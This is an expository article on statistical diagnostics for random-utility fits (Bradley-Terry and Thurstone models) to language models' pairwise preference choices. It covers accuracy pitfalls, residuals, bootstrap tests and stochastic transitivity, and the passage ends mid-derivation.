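# Testing whether one utility scale describes a language model's choices: residual diagnostics for random-utility fits

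## What does a random-utility fit assume about a language model's choices?

Researchers can study what a language model tends to favour by prompting it with descriptions of two outcomes, say a fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse, and recording which one it picks. They repeat this over many pairs, then look for a number for each outcome, its utility, such that the model usually picks the outcome with the higher number. If such numbers exist, a few hundred of them summarise many thousands of choices. Researchers call this regularity a preference, without implying that the model experiences anything.

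A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its answers to different questions may contradict each other. Statisticians handle this with a random-utility model, which assumes that each outcome's utility varies at random and that the language model chooses the outcome with the higher utility on that draw. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed one such model in 1927, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed another in 1952. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews later uses of these models, including comparisons of soft drinks, chess players and scientific journals.

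A random-utility fit can predict most choices and still make systematic errors. These errors appear in the residuals, which are the observed choice frequency for each pair minus the frequency the fitted model predicts. Residuals that exceed sampling noise and follow a pattern are structured misfit. The assumptions behind the formula determine what a given pattern rules out.

### From a prompt to a choice matrix

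Several recent studies follow the procedure in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025). The prompt gives short descriptions of two states of the world, labelled A and B, and asks the language model to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. This is a forced choice because the prompt does not offer "neither" or "equal" as an answer. The states range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth.

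One answer is weak evidence because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution that it computes from the prompt. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens that distribution, and a temperature of 1.0 leaves it unchanged. For most experiments, Mazeika and colleagues run each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0. They also swap the order of the two options and pool the counts from both orders, so a model that always answers "A" regardless of content is recorded as choosing each option half the time.

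The pooled counts give the choice matrix, the table of probabilities $p(x,y)$ that the language model picks $x$ over $y$:

$$p(x,y)=\frac{\text{times } x \text{ beat } y}{\text{times } x \text{ beat } y+\text{times } y \text{ beat } x},\qquad p(y,x)=1-p(x,y).$$

With 20 answers to a pair, an entry has a standard error of about 0.11 when the true probability is one half, so an observed 0.6 is weak evidence that $x$ wins more often than it loses.

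The rule for counting unusable answers also affects the matrix. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, query every pair of 50 items in both orders and in four wordings, with random letters as labels, and discard any answer that names neither label. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts an unusable answer as half a vote for each option. Suppose 20 queries produce 12 answers for $x$, 2 for $y$ and 6 refusals. The first rule puts the frequency of choosing $x$ at $12/14$, or 0.86, and the second puts it at $15/20$, or 0.75. If refusals are concentrated in one topic, the half-vote rule pulls that topic's entries toward one half, and an analyst could later mistake this for a fact about the outcomes.

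### The three formulas

The Bradley-Terry model gives each outcome one score $s$ and sets the log-odds of a choice equal to the difference between two scores:

$$\log\frac{p(x,y)}{1-p(x,y)}=s(x)-s(y).$$

A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that the model chooses $x$ 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Thurstone's approach starts from the random draws themselves. In the equal-variance version, the utility of $x$ is a normal draw with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the utility of $y$ is an independent normal draw with mean $\mu(y)$ and the same $\sigma$, and the higher draw wins. The difference between the draws is then normal as well, with variance $2\sigma^2$, which gives

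$$p(x,y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$. The mean sets an outcome's position on the scale. The shared $\sigma$ only sets the scale's unit, because doubling it along with every mean changes no prediction. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) sets $\sigma$ to 1.

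Cattelan writes the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models in one form, $p(x,y)=F(\mu(x)-\mu(y))$, where $F$ is a logistic curve in Bradley-Terry and a normal curve in Thurstone. After rescaling, the two curves differ by at most about 0.01, so the choice of curve matters little except for pairs in which one option is almost always chosen.

The unequal-variance Thurstone model is a bigger step. Each outcome now has its own standard deviation as well as its own mean:

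$$p(x,y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{d_{xy}}\right),\qquad d_{xy}=\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2+\sigma(y)^2}.$$

The divisor $d_{xy}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws. A large $\sigma(x)$ therefore pulls the choice probabilities toward one half in every comparison that includes $x$. A vaguely worded outcome might behave like this. For 500 outcomes, the Bradley-Terry and equal-variance models each have 499 free parameters, and the unequal-variance model has 998.

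None of the three has a natural zero. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so analysts need a convention, such as making the scores sum to zero or setting one reference outcome to zero. The sign of a fitted utility therefore doesn't show whether the language model likes that outcome. Cattelan points out that two judges can make identical choices even if one likes everything on the list and the other dislikes all of it.

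All three formulas also assume independent draws, so an unusually high draw for $x$ does not make a high or low draw for $y$ more likely. Not every definition of "random-utility model" includes that assumption. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, test a general version in which the utilities may have any joint distribution, as long as exact ties have probability zero. That version is equivalent to a mixture of complete rankings, with one ranking drawn for each judgment. Chawla and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, to mean fixed scores plus independent and identically distributed noise. The unequal-variance Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted meets only the general definition, because its noise variance differs from outcome to outcome. A test that rejects "random utility" in the narrow sense therefore does not necessarily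 reject their model.

### One pair by hand

In an invented example, $x$ is receiving a horse and $y$ is receiving a kayak. The language model picks the horse in 9 of 10 answers when the horse comes first and in 6 of 10 when it comes second. Pooling the two orders gives 15 of 20, so $p(x,y)=0.75$.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a choice probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1 and a score gap of $\log 3 = 1.10$. In the equal-variance Thurstone model with $\sigma=1$, the gap is $\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = \sqrt2 \times 0.674 = 0.95$. In the unequal-variance model, different gaps can reproduce the 0.75 exactly, depending on the standard deviations. The gap is 0.95 if both standard deviations are 1, and 1.51 if they are 1 and 2.

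Data from a single pair therefore can't contradict any of these models, but data that include a third outcome can. Let $z$ be receiving \$10, and suppose the language model also chooses the kayak over $z$ 75% of the time. Each of these models now predicts how often the language model will choose the horse over the \$10.

| Model | Predicted $p(x,z)$ |
| --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.90 |
| Thurstone, equal variances | 0.91 |
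| Thurstone, kayak's standard deviation 2, the others 1 | 0.98 |
| Thurstone, kayak's standard deviation 1, the others 2 | 0.86 |

The first two models predict a value near 0.9. The unequal-variance model's prediction can be higher or lower depending on the spreads, which only further comparisons involving the same outcomes can determine.

Cattelan fits an equal-variance Thurstone model to the choices of 303 Vienna students among six universities for a semester abroad, counting no preference as half a vote for each university in the pair. London scores 0.982, Paris 0.561 and Stockholm 0. The model predicts that a student prefers one university to another with probability $p=\Phi(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference between their scores. For London against Paris, it predicts $\Phi(0.421)=0.66$, and the observed share is $199/303$, also 0.66. For London against Stockholm, it predicts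 0.84 and the observed share is 0.86. The residual of about 0.02 is roughly one standard error, so this pair gives no reason to doubt the scale.

### How Mazeika and colleagues fitted 500 outcomes

The unequal-variance model gives each outcome its own mean and variance and assumes independent draws. Mazeika and colleagues applied it to 500 outcomes and 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reuses the outcome set but counts 510 outcomes in 30 value categories.

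Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so collecting 20 answers for every pair would take about 2.5 million queries for each language model. Smaller studies can cover every pair. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, queried all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each. Mazeika and colleagues instead used the fit to choose which pairs to query.

They begin with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, query those pairs and fit the model. Then they score each unqueried pair by the gap between its two fitted means and by the number of comparisons its two outcomes have had so far. They draw the next batch from pairs that rank low on both, loosen the cut-offs if too few qualify, and fill any remaining places at random. After querying the batch, they refit the model and repeat the process. For the same number of queries, this gave higher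 accuracy than random selection.

The procedure tends to skip pairs with distant means. This makes sense if one scale is roughly right, because those pairs nearly always go the expected way and so add little information. But it also makes misfit harder to detect. If a language model regularly picked some low-scoring outcome over one far above it, that would be strong evidence against a single scale, yet the procedure would be unlikely to test that pair. The initial random pairs give some protection, though they are a small part of the whole matrix.

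As an optional last step, the analyst may add "pseudolabels" for pairs that nobody queried and refit once more as if these were data. Pseudolabels are the fit's own predictions wherever its confidence passes a threshold, so they agree with the fit almost by definition. The analyst has to leave those pairs out when computing residuals, or the table will fill up with small residuals that don't reflect any choice the language model made.

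Mazeika and colleagues then take goodness of fit, chiefly accuracy on held-out comparisons, as a measure of how coherent the choices are.

### What softmax guarantees

There is a sense in which a language model's choices follow a random-utility model automatically. For every token $i$ in its vocabulary, a language model computes a raw score $u_i$, called a logit. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities at temperature $\tau$:

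$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is itself an exact random-utility model. Add to each logit an independent random shock from the standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell shape), multiplied by $\tau$, and pick the token with the highest total. To find how often token $i$ wins, hold its shock fixed. The chance that every rival falls short is then a product of Gumbel distribution functions. Averaging that product over all values of $i$'s own shock gives

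$$\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}},$$

which is the softmax formula rearranged.

For a choice between the letters A and B, the terms for all other tokens cancel, and the log-odds equal $(u_A-u_B)/\tau$. This is the form of the Bradley-Terry model, and it holds whether the language model has firm, stable leanings or responds to the number of commas in each option. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some logit gap. A single one-token choice therefore fits a logit model because of how decoding works, and the fit is not evidence about utility.

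Logits, however, are specific to a prompt. The model computes one logit for the horse's label when the alternative is the kayak and another when the alternative is \$10, and nothing in the architecture constrains how the two are related. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat stability across separate menus as a restriction to test.

Write $L(x,y)$ for the log-odds of $x$ over $y$ in the prompt that compares those two. The Bradley-Terry model claims that $L(x,y)=s(x)-s(y)$, with the same $s(x)$ whatever the opponent. For any three outcomes it follows that

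$$L(x,z)=[s(x)-s(y)]+[s(y)-s(z)]=L(x,y)+L(y,z).$$

Conversely, if log-odds add up in this way for every three outcomes, then the scores $s(x)=L(x,r)$, for any fixed reference outcome $r$, reproduce the log-odds of every pair. Additivity is therefore the only testable constraint that the Bradley-Terry model places on the log-odds. With 500 outcomes, 499 free scores determine all 124,750 pairwise log-odds, so once the 499 log-odds against the reference are set, the other 124,251 are fixed.

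Additivity is a stronger condition than a consistent ranking. If the horse in the earlier example beat the \$10 only 75% of the time, the same rate as in the other two pairs, the ranking would still be consistent, with the horse first, the kayak second and the money third. But $L(x,z)$ would be 1.10 instead of the 2.20 that additivity requires, and a Bradley-Terry model that matched the first two pairs would overestimate the horse's win rate against the \$10 by 15 percentage points. The equal-variance Thurstone model also requires additivity, but of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve, instead of the log-odds. In the unequal-variance model, simple additivity fails because each pair has its own denominator.

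### Token probabilities in place of repeated answers

A researcher who can see the probabilities that a language model assigns to its next token does not need to estimate choice probabilities from repeated answers. Wasson and colleagues label the two options "1" and "2", read the probability of each label as the first token of the reply, and divide each by their sum. This takes one query for each order of the options, and the same prompt returns the same value every time, which removes the main source of sampling noise. A residual of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from sampling noise with 20 answers, but here it is a real discrepancy between the fit and that prompt's probabilities.

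Using token probabilities also avoids the infinite log-odds estimate that results when $x$ wins all 20 answers. A token probability of 0.999 gives log-odds of 6.9, which an additivity check can use. Buchanan and Foster can also correct for option order on the log-odds scale by taking half the difference between the two presentations, which cancels any constant bonus for the first position.

The method depends on the labels holding most of the probability. In the five language models that Wasson and colleagues tested, the labels held between 98.4% and 99.99% on average. The Llama 3.1 family was the exception in Buchanan and Foster's sample. The 70B version put about a quarter of its probability on tokens outside the menu, and the 8B version put about a tenth there. The intended answers can hold a much smaller share in other formats. When Nutter and colleagues used sentence completions to test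 whether language models treat an entity as real, the two target words had a median share below 5% in four of seven phrasings for one model and five of seven for another. Their estimates from token probabilities still correlated at 0.97 with estimates from sampled answers, although the sampled answers showed sharper contrasts.

The other limit is access to token probabilities. Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which does not expose them, and switched off reasoning in the language models they tested because they could not extract token probabilities after the models had reasoned. For a language model that reasons before it answers, the probability of the final letter is an average over all the reasoning texts it might have written. Chawla and colleagues estimate this average by sampling repeatedly and recording only the final choice, which brings back sampling noise.

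## Why can a fit that predicts most choices still be wrong?

Studies that fit a utility scale to a language model usually report how often the scale predicts choices not used in the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues call this figure utility model accuracy. They set some pairs of outcomes aside and fit the scale to the rest. The scale is correct on a held-out pair if the predicted probability and the observed frequency fall on the same side of one half. By this measure, the scale for OpenAI's GPT-4o is 92.0% accurate.

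### What the cut at one half discards

Suppose a fit gives $x$ a probability of 0.90 against $y$, and the language model picks $x$ in 60 of 100 answers. The pair counts as correct because both 0.90 and 0.60 are above one half. But if the true probability were 0.90, the number of wins in 100 answers would have a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 3, so 60 wins is ten standard deviations below the mean. Now suppose the fit gives the first outcome in another pair a probability of 0.52, and the language model picks it in 9 of 20 answers. That pair counts as an error, although a true probability of 0.52 would produce 9 or fewer wins about a third of the time.

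The cut also discards most of the information in the fitted model. In the Bradley-Terry model and both Thurstone models, the predicted probability is above one half exactly when $x$ has the higher score or mean. The distances between outcomes, their variances and the shape of the curve don't affect accuracy, so it tests only the ranking. If an analyst replaced the means in an unequal-variance fit to 500 outcomes with the numbers 1 to 500, in the same order, and gave every outcome the same variance, the accuracy would not change.

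Accuracy therefore can't reveal the failure of additivity in the earlier example, where the horse was chosen over the \$10 only 75% of the time, because a Bradley-Terry fit still predicts the majority choice in all three pairs. In general, some set of scores reaches 100% accuracy whenever the majority choices are consistent with a single ranking, which is the weakest of the transitivity conditions.

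### How the choice of pairs moves accuracy

Even a fit with exactly the right probabilities gets some pairs wrong, because the less probable option can be chosen more often by chance. The table gives the expected accuracy of such a fit, counting a tied pair as half correct.

| True probability | 20 answers per pair | 100 answers per pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 67% | 84% |
| 0.60 | 81% | 98% |
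| 0.75 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.95 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With 20 answers per pair, a perfect fit would score only 67% on a test made up of pairs whose true choice probability is 0.55. A fit that wrongly predicts 0.99 for pairs whose true probability is 0.75 would score 99% on those pairs. An analyst can therefore raise accuracy by adding a few extreme outcomes, such as an asteroid impact, to a list of small gifts, because nearly every pair that includes them is easy to predict.

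Adaptive sampling can lower held-out accuracy. The procedure that Mazeika and colleagues use prioritizes pairs whose fitted means are close, and by default it queries $2N\log_2 N$ pairs for $N$ outcomes, or about 9,000 of the 124,750 pairs when $N$ is 500. If the held-out pairs come from that selection, they include more hard pairs than a random sample of all pairs would. An accuracy of 90% on them may therefore reflect a better fit than 95% on a random sample.

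The same problem affects comparisons between language models. Mazeika and colleagues find that accuracy rises with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (the correlation is 0.76), and conclude that preferences become more coherent as models get larger. But the larger models in their data are also more decisive, meaning their choice probabilities lie further from one half. As the table shows, this alone raises accuracy, even if the utility scale describes small and large models' probabilities equally well, so it may explain some of the trend.

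### Single answers and whole pairs

An analyst with 20 answers per pair can hold out 4 answers from every pair, or all 20 answers from some pairs. The first method is a weak test of a utility scale, because a lookup table of the observed frequency for each pair would predict the held-out answers well without containing a scale. The table could not predict answers for a pair that was held out entirely. That requires structure that carries over from other pairs, which a utility scale is supposed to provide.

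Chawla and colleagues compare a single Bradley-Terry scale with a mixture of several by testing how well each predicts held-out pairs. They assign each pair at random to one of five groups, fit the models to four groups, and predict every comparison in the fifth, repeating this until each group has served as the test. They keep both presentation orders and all four wordings of a pair in the same group, so that no model is tested on a reordered or reworded version of a comparison it was fitted to. They score the predictions by mean squared error instead of accuracy, so a prediction of 0.90 for an observed 0.60 counts as an error.

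Accuracy on held-out single answers also has a ceiling. If a language model chooses $x$ over $y$ 62% of the time, no method can predict its individual answers to that question with more than 62% accuracy in the long run. This ceiling matters for the results in Tim's *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, which used 43,960 questions. Each question lets a language model express two competing values, such as "legal justice" and "experience sharing", and a grader scores how strongly the reply expresses each one. Tim fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these contests between values on 50 random splits, with 90% of the contests for fitting and 10% for testing. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4.

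o4-mini's values may be less coherent than Grok-4's, or o4-mini may follow one scale faithfully but have smaller gaps between its values. The scores are also imprecise, because there are 3,302 values and each appears in only about 27 contests on average. Tim suggests that smaller gaps could also explain why, in a later test in multi-turn conversations, GPT-4.1-mini's behaviour matched its ranking less well than other models' behaviour matched theirs. The gap between "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" was 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 for Grok-4, which correspond to Bradley-Terry probabilities of 0.85 and 0.999.

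### High accuracy as evidence of coherence

Mazeika and colleagues fitted their model to a simulated respondent that answers "A" or "B" by coin flip. The fit was 50.3% accurate, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o. They argue that random choices are very unlikely to fit a utility scale well, so a good fit distinguishes coherent preferences from noise.

This is a good argument against random choice, but a language model's choices can be far from random and still depart systematically from a single scale. Suppose that 50 of 500 outcomes concern one topic, and that the model reverses its usual ranking in a third of the 22,500 pairs that compare one of these outcomes with one of the other 450. The 7,500 reversed pairs all involve the same topic, but they make up only 6% of all pairs, so a scale that gets every other pair right would be 94% accurate.

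*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports 28 fitted utility scales, one for each combination of seven language models and four sets of outcomes. Three of the sets cover lives saved, grouped by religion, species or country, and the fourth covers political policies. The researchers held out 5% of the pairs in each set and predicted the choices between them with a mean accuracy of 0.944, ranging from 0.889 to 1.000. They concluded that a single coherent utility ranking describes each model's choices well.

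Many of those held-out pairs were probably easy. The religion outcomes run from saving 1 person to saving 1,000, and within each religion the fitted utility almost always rises with the number saved. Mean accuracy is highest for the religion outcomes, at 0.986, and lowest for the policies, which have no such number, at 0.921. The researchers also asked their questions at temperature 0, where a language model gives nearly the same answer to a repeated prompt. With one prompt for each order of the two options, the frequency with which the model chooses a given option is almost always 0, one half or 1. Such data can support a ranking, but they provide little evidence about whether the fitted probabilities are right.

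The researchers then tested whether the utilities predicted effort. Each language model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident postmortems and translations, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other language models judged the texts without seeing the promise. Texts written for the high-utility outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Texts written after an explicit appeal to try hard won 76.8%, and the appeal had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could recognise better work.

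The scales may still have fitted the choices well, since a scale could describe every forced choice perfectly and have no bearing on how well a language model writes. High held-out accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an outcome works as an incentive. Fitted utility did match the models' answers more closely in a task that resembled the original questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

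*How AI Systems Think About Education* uses accuracy in a similar way. Its scale correctly predicts GPT-5.1's choice between teaching scenarios in 9,554 of 10,296 pairs (92.79%), and Autenrieth concludes that a one-dimensional utility function approximates the choices well. Measuring accuracy on the same pairs used to fit the scale inflates it, but probably only slightly, because the fit has 286 free parameters and over 10,000 pairs.

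The design of the scenarios probably matters more. Autenrieth wrote three for each of 48 educational principles: one that embodies the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. Many comparisons therefore pair an attractive scenario with an unattractive one, and GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times in 74% of pairs. Another 1,018 pairs split exactly five to five, and a cutoff at one half doesn't determine how to score a tie. If half of those ties counted as errors, they would account for 509 of the 742 errors. In that case, the accuracy figure depends heavily on how ties are scored, and it's hard to say how many pairs contradict the scale.

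### Measures that keep the size of the error

Let $n$ be the number of answers for a pair, $f$ the observed frequency of choosing $x$, and $\hat p$ the predicted probability. The raw residual, $f-\hat p$, measures the error in units of probability. In the example with 60 wins in 100 and a prediction of 0.90, it is $-0.30$. A residual of that size is much weaker evidence against the fit when $n=5$ than when $n=100$.

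The Pearson residual divides the raw residual by the standard deviation that $f$ would have if the prediction were right:

$$r_P=\frac{f-\hat p}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}}=\frac{-0.30}{0.03}=-10.$$

If the model is right, most Pearson residuals lie between $-2$ and 2, but they can mislead when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the fit gives $x$ a 0.999 probability of being chosen over another option, and $x$ loses once in 20 answers. The Pearson residual is $-6.9$, which would normally suggest a serious misfit. But even if the prediction is right, $x$ would lose at least once in 20 answers about 2% of the time, so a large matrix with many such pairs will probably contain some residuals this large.

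The deviance residual is less prone to this. It compares how probable the answers are under the prediction with how probable they would be if the prediction equalled the observed frequency:

$$r_D=\operatorname{sign}(f-\hat p)\sqrt{2n\left[f\log\frac{f}{\hat p}+(1-f)\log\frac{1-f}{1-\hat p}\right]}.$$

When $f$ is 0 or 1, the term multiplied by zero drops out. The one loss in 20 now gives a residual of $-2.4$, while the 60 wins in 100 still give $-7.9$.

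Log loss summarises a whole test set. For each answer, the analyst takes the probability that the fit gave to the answer that occurred, and averages the negative logarithms. For the pair with 60 wins the log loss is

$$-(0.6\log 0.9+0.4\log 0.1)=0.98.$$

A prediction of 0.5 would score 0.69, and lower is better, so the fit does worse than a coin flip on a pair counted as correct when measuring accuracy. The best possible score for this pair is 0.67, from a prediction of 0.60. Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, and becomes infinite if the fit assigns zero probability to a choice that occurs, so a few pairs can dominate the average.

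A calibration plot shows whether a fit is overconfident across many pairs. The analyst orders the two options in each pair so that the predicted probability of choosing the first is at least one half, groups pairs with similar predictions, and plots each group's average observed frequency against its average prediction. If the fit is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. For one pair with 20 answers and a prediction of 0.90, the standard deviation of the observed frequency is 0.067. For a group of 50 such pairs, it is about 0.009, which is small enough to detect an average observed frequency of 0.87 instead of 0.90.

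Averaging over a group of pairs can cancel errors. If the predicted probabilities are 0.1 too high for pairs about money and 0.1 too low for pairs about animals, a group with equal numbers of both will sit on the diagonal of the calibration plot. A well-calibrated fit can therefore still have systematic errors, so the analyst has to look at the residuals for individual pairs as well.

All these measures have a noise floor, the error that remains even when the predictions are exactly right. For raw residuals, this error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true probability and $n$ is the number of answers for the pair. For an evenly split pair, that is 0.16 with 10 answers and 0.05 with 100. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a respondent that chose by coin flip and measured its decisiveness as the average frequency of the majority choice. It scored 58.7% instead of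 50%. With 20 fair flips per pair, the expected score from chance alone is 58.8%.

An analyst can estimate the floor without assuming that the fit is correct. If the $n$ answers are independent and have the same probability, $f(1-f)/(n-1)$ equals the sampling variance of $f$ on average. Subtracting this estimate from the squared raw residual of each held-out pair and averaging over many pairs gives an estimate of the squared error in the predictions themselves.

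### Simulating data from the fitted model

A coin-flip baseline shows how random answers would score. To judge whether one scale is adequate, the analyst needs to know how a language model that really followed the fitted scale would score. A parametric bootstrap answers this by simulation:

1. Fit the model to the real answers and compute a statistic, such as the sum of squared Pearson residuals.
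2. Use the fitted probabilities to simulate a new set of answers, with the same pairs and the same number of answers for each.
3. Fit the model again to the simulated answers and compute the same statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Count how many simulated values are at least as extreme as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

The refitting in step 3 matters because a fit adapts to some of the noise in its own data, which makes its residuals smaller. With 998 parameters and about 9,000 pairs, the sum of squared Pearson residuals would be roughly 8,000 under a correct model. If the analyst compared the simulated answers with the original fit instead, the simulated sums would average about 9,000. A sum of this size varies by chance by only a hundred or two, so the difference of about 1,000 could hide a large misfit. If earlier answers determined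 which pairs to query, the simulation should repeat that selection too.

The simulation must also treat the two presentation orders separately. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, each pair appears five times in each order, so a language model that always picks the first option gives each option five wins out of ten. Ten fair coin flips would split evenly only 25% of the time. If all 1,018 tied pairs came from coin flips, about 3,100 more pairs should have had other win rates, but only 1,672 other pairs have win rates strictly between 0 and 1. Many of the ties therefore probably come from GPT-5.1 choosing by position. For these pairs, a simulation that draws ten independent answers at 0.5 would produce widely varying win rates, although the real ones hardly vary, and so would overestimate the noise floor.

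The test statistic determines which kinds of misfit the test can find. An analyst who suspects misfit on a particular topic can use the average residual for that topic, and one who suspects a few bad pairs can use the largest residual. Chawla and colleagues use the average size of transitivity violations. They also simulate from a null model that is more flexible than Bradley-Terry because it uses the data to estimate the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities, rather than assuming a logistic or normal shape. If their test rejects this model, the reason can't be a wrong choice between the logistic and normal curves.

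Accuracy can serve as the test statistic. If answers simulated from the fitted scale give accuracies between 91% and 93%, an observed 92% is consistent with a single scale. If they give 97% to 98%, the same 92% is evidence against it. With 100,000 answers, a bootstrap can reject a scale whose predictions are off by only a percentage point or two, so the analyst should report the size of the residuals alongside the p-value.

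## What does each grade of stochastic transitivity rule out?

A large residual shows that a fitted scale mispredicts the choices for a pair, but not which of its assumptions is wrong. A pattern of choices that rules out the Bradley-Terry model may still fit a more flexible model that gives each outcome one position on one scale. Tests of stochastic transitivity help show whether only the Bradley-Terry model fails or the single scale does too. They compare three entries of the choice matrix at a time and need no fitted scores.

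### Three claims in one formula

The Bradley-Terry model makes three claims about a choice matrix, each stronger than the one before:

- One order exists. There are utilities $u$ such that $p(x,y)\ge 1/2$ exactly when $u(x)\ge u(y)$.
- Only the utility gap matters. There is an increasing curve $F$ such that $p(x,y)=F(u(x)-u(y))$ for every pair.
- The curve $F$ is logistic.

The claim about the logistic curve is the easiest to break. It requires log-odds to add up across any three outcomes, which He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, write in a form that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959:

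$$p(x,y)\,p(y,z)\,p(z,x)=p(x,z)\,p(z,y)\,p(y,x).$$

The two sides are the probabilities that three independent answers form a cycle in one direction or the other. In the earlier example, the equal-variance Thurstone model gave 0.75 for the horse over the kayak, 0.75 for the kayak over the \$10 and 0.91 for the horse over the \$10. The products are 0.050 and 0.057, so this model breaks Luce's rule slightly, although its probabilities depend only on the utility gap.

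Two common nuisances also change only the curve. A language model might answer a fixed share of all questions by coin flip (the lapse rate), which pulls every probability toward one half by the same proportion. Or it might give the first option a constant bonus in log-odds, in which case pooling both orders makes each probability the average of two logistic curves. In both cases the probability still increases with the utility gap, so neither nuisance can explain a failure of the other two claims.

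Testing whether only the utility gap matters takes four outcomes. If the gap between outcomes 1 and 2 is larger than the gap between 3 and 4, then the gap between 1 and 3 must be larger than the gap between 2 and 4, because both statements amount to $u_1+u_4>u_2+u_3$. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes a car buyer who breaks this rule. The buyer picks car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 over car 4 every time. No curve $F$ can produce all four probabilities, because the first two require the gap between 1 and 2 to be larger than the gap between 3 and 4, while the last two require the gap between 1 and 3 to be smaller than the gap between 2 and 4.

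The buyer still has a clear order, from car 1 down to car 4. The numbers could arise if the buyer always takes the more economical car when fuel economy differs a lot, and otherwise chooses by comfort. Shah and colleagues also prove that such misfit can persist in large matrices. For any number of outcomes from four upward, some matrices with one clear order differ from every gap-only model, whatever its curve, by at least a fixed mean squared error.

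### The three conditions

All three grades of stochastic transitivity apply when $p(x,y)\ge 1/2$ and $p(y,z)\ge 1/2$. They differ in what they then require of $p(x,z)$.

| Grade | Requirement | If $p(x,y)=0.6$ and $p(y,z)=0.8$ | Equivalent model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | $p(x,z)\ge 1/2$ | at least 0.5 | utility gap divided by a difficulty specific to the pair |
| Moderate | $p(x,z)\ge\min\{p(x,y),p(y,z)\}$ | at least 0.6 | utility gap divided by a distance |
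| Strong | $p(x,z)\ge\max\{p(x,y),p(y,z)\}$ | at least 0.8 | any function that rises with $u(x)$ and falls with $u(y)$ |

The equivalences hold except for details about exact ties and probabilities of 0 and 1. Three probabilities picked uniformly at random satisfy the weak condition 75% of the time, the moderate one 50% and the strong one 25%. With more outcomes, the conditions become much harder to satisfy by chance. For five outcomes, only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of majority choices have no cycles.

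Weak transitivity requires the choices to fit a single ranking, in which $x$ ranks at least as high as $y$ when $p(x,y)\ge 1/2$. Numbering the outcomes from the bottom of the ranking to the top gives each a utility. The condition restricts only which side of 1/2 each probability falls on, so $p(x,y)=0.95$, $p(y,z)=0.95$ and $p(x,z)=0.51$ satisfy it.

Exact ties can break weak transitivity without forming a cycle. Suppose a language model splits evenly between $x$ and $y$ and between $x$ and $z$, but picks $y$ over $z$ 70% of the time. Weak transitivity fails because $z$ ties with $x$ and $x$ ties with $y$, but $z$ usually loses to $y$. If $x$ won 49% of both tied comparisons instead, there would be no violation. A language model that chooses by position produces many exact ties once the analyst pools the two orders, so it makes sense to count such triads separately from cycles.

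Shah and colleagues define strong transitivity using a choice matrix whose rows and columns are sorted from the best outcome to the worst. The condition holds when the probabilities never fall from left to right along a row and never rise from top to bottom down a column. This means that if $x$ ranks above $y$, $x$ is at least as likely as $y$ to be chosen over any given outcome. The car buyer's choices can meet this condition even though they don't depend on the gap alone, so strong transitivity is the weaker claim.

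Moderate stochastic transitivity holds exactly when, for every threshold from one half up, the relation "is chosen over at least that often" is transitive. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, if A beats B at least 70% of the time and B beats C at least 70% of the time, then A must beat C at least 70% of the time. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, check the thresholds 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A language model can pass all three checks and still violate the moderate condition at a threshold between them.

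### Equal noise implies the strong form

Let the utility of each outcome be $U(x)=\mu(x)+\varepsilon(x)$, where the noise terms are independent and come from one distribution of any shape. The language model picks $x$ over $y$ when

$$\varepsilon(y)-\varepsilon(x)<\mu(x)-\mu(y).$$

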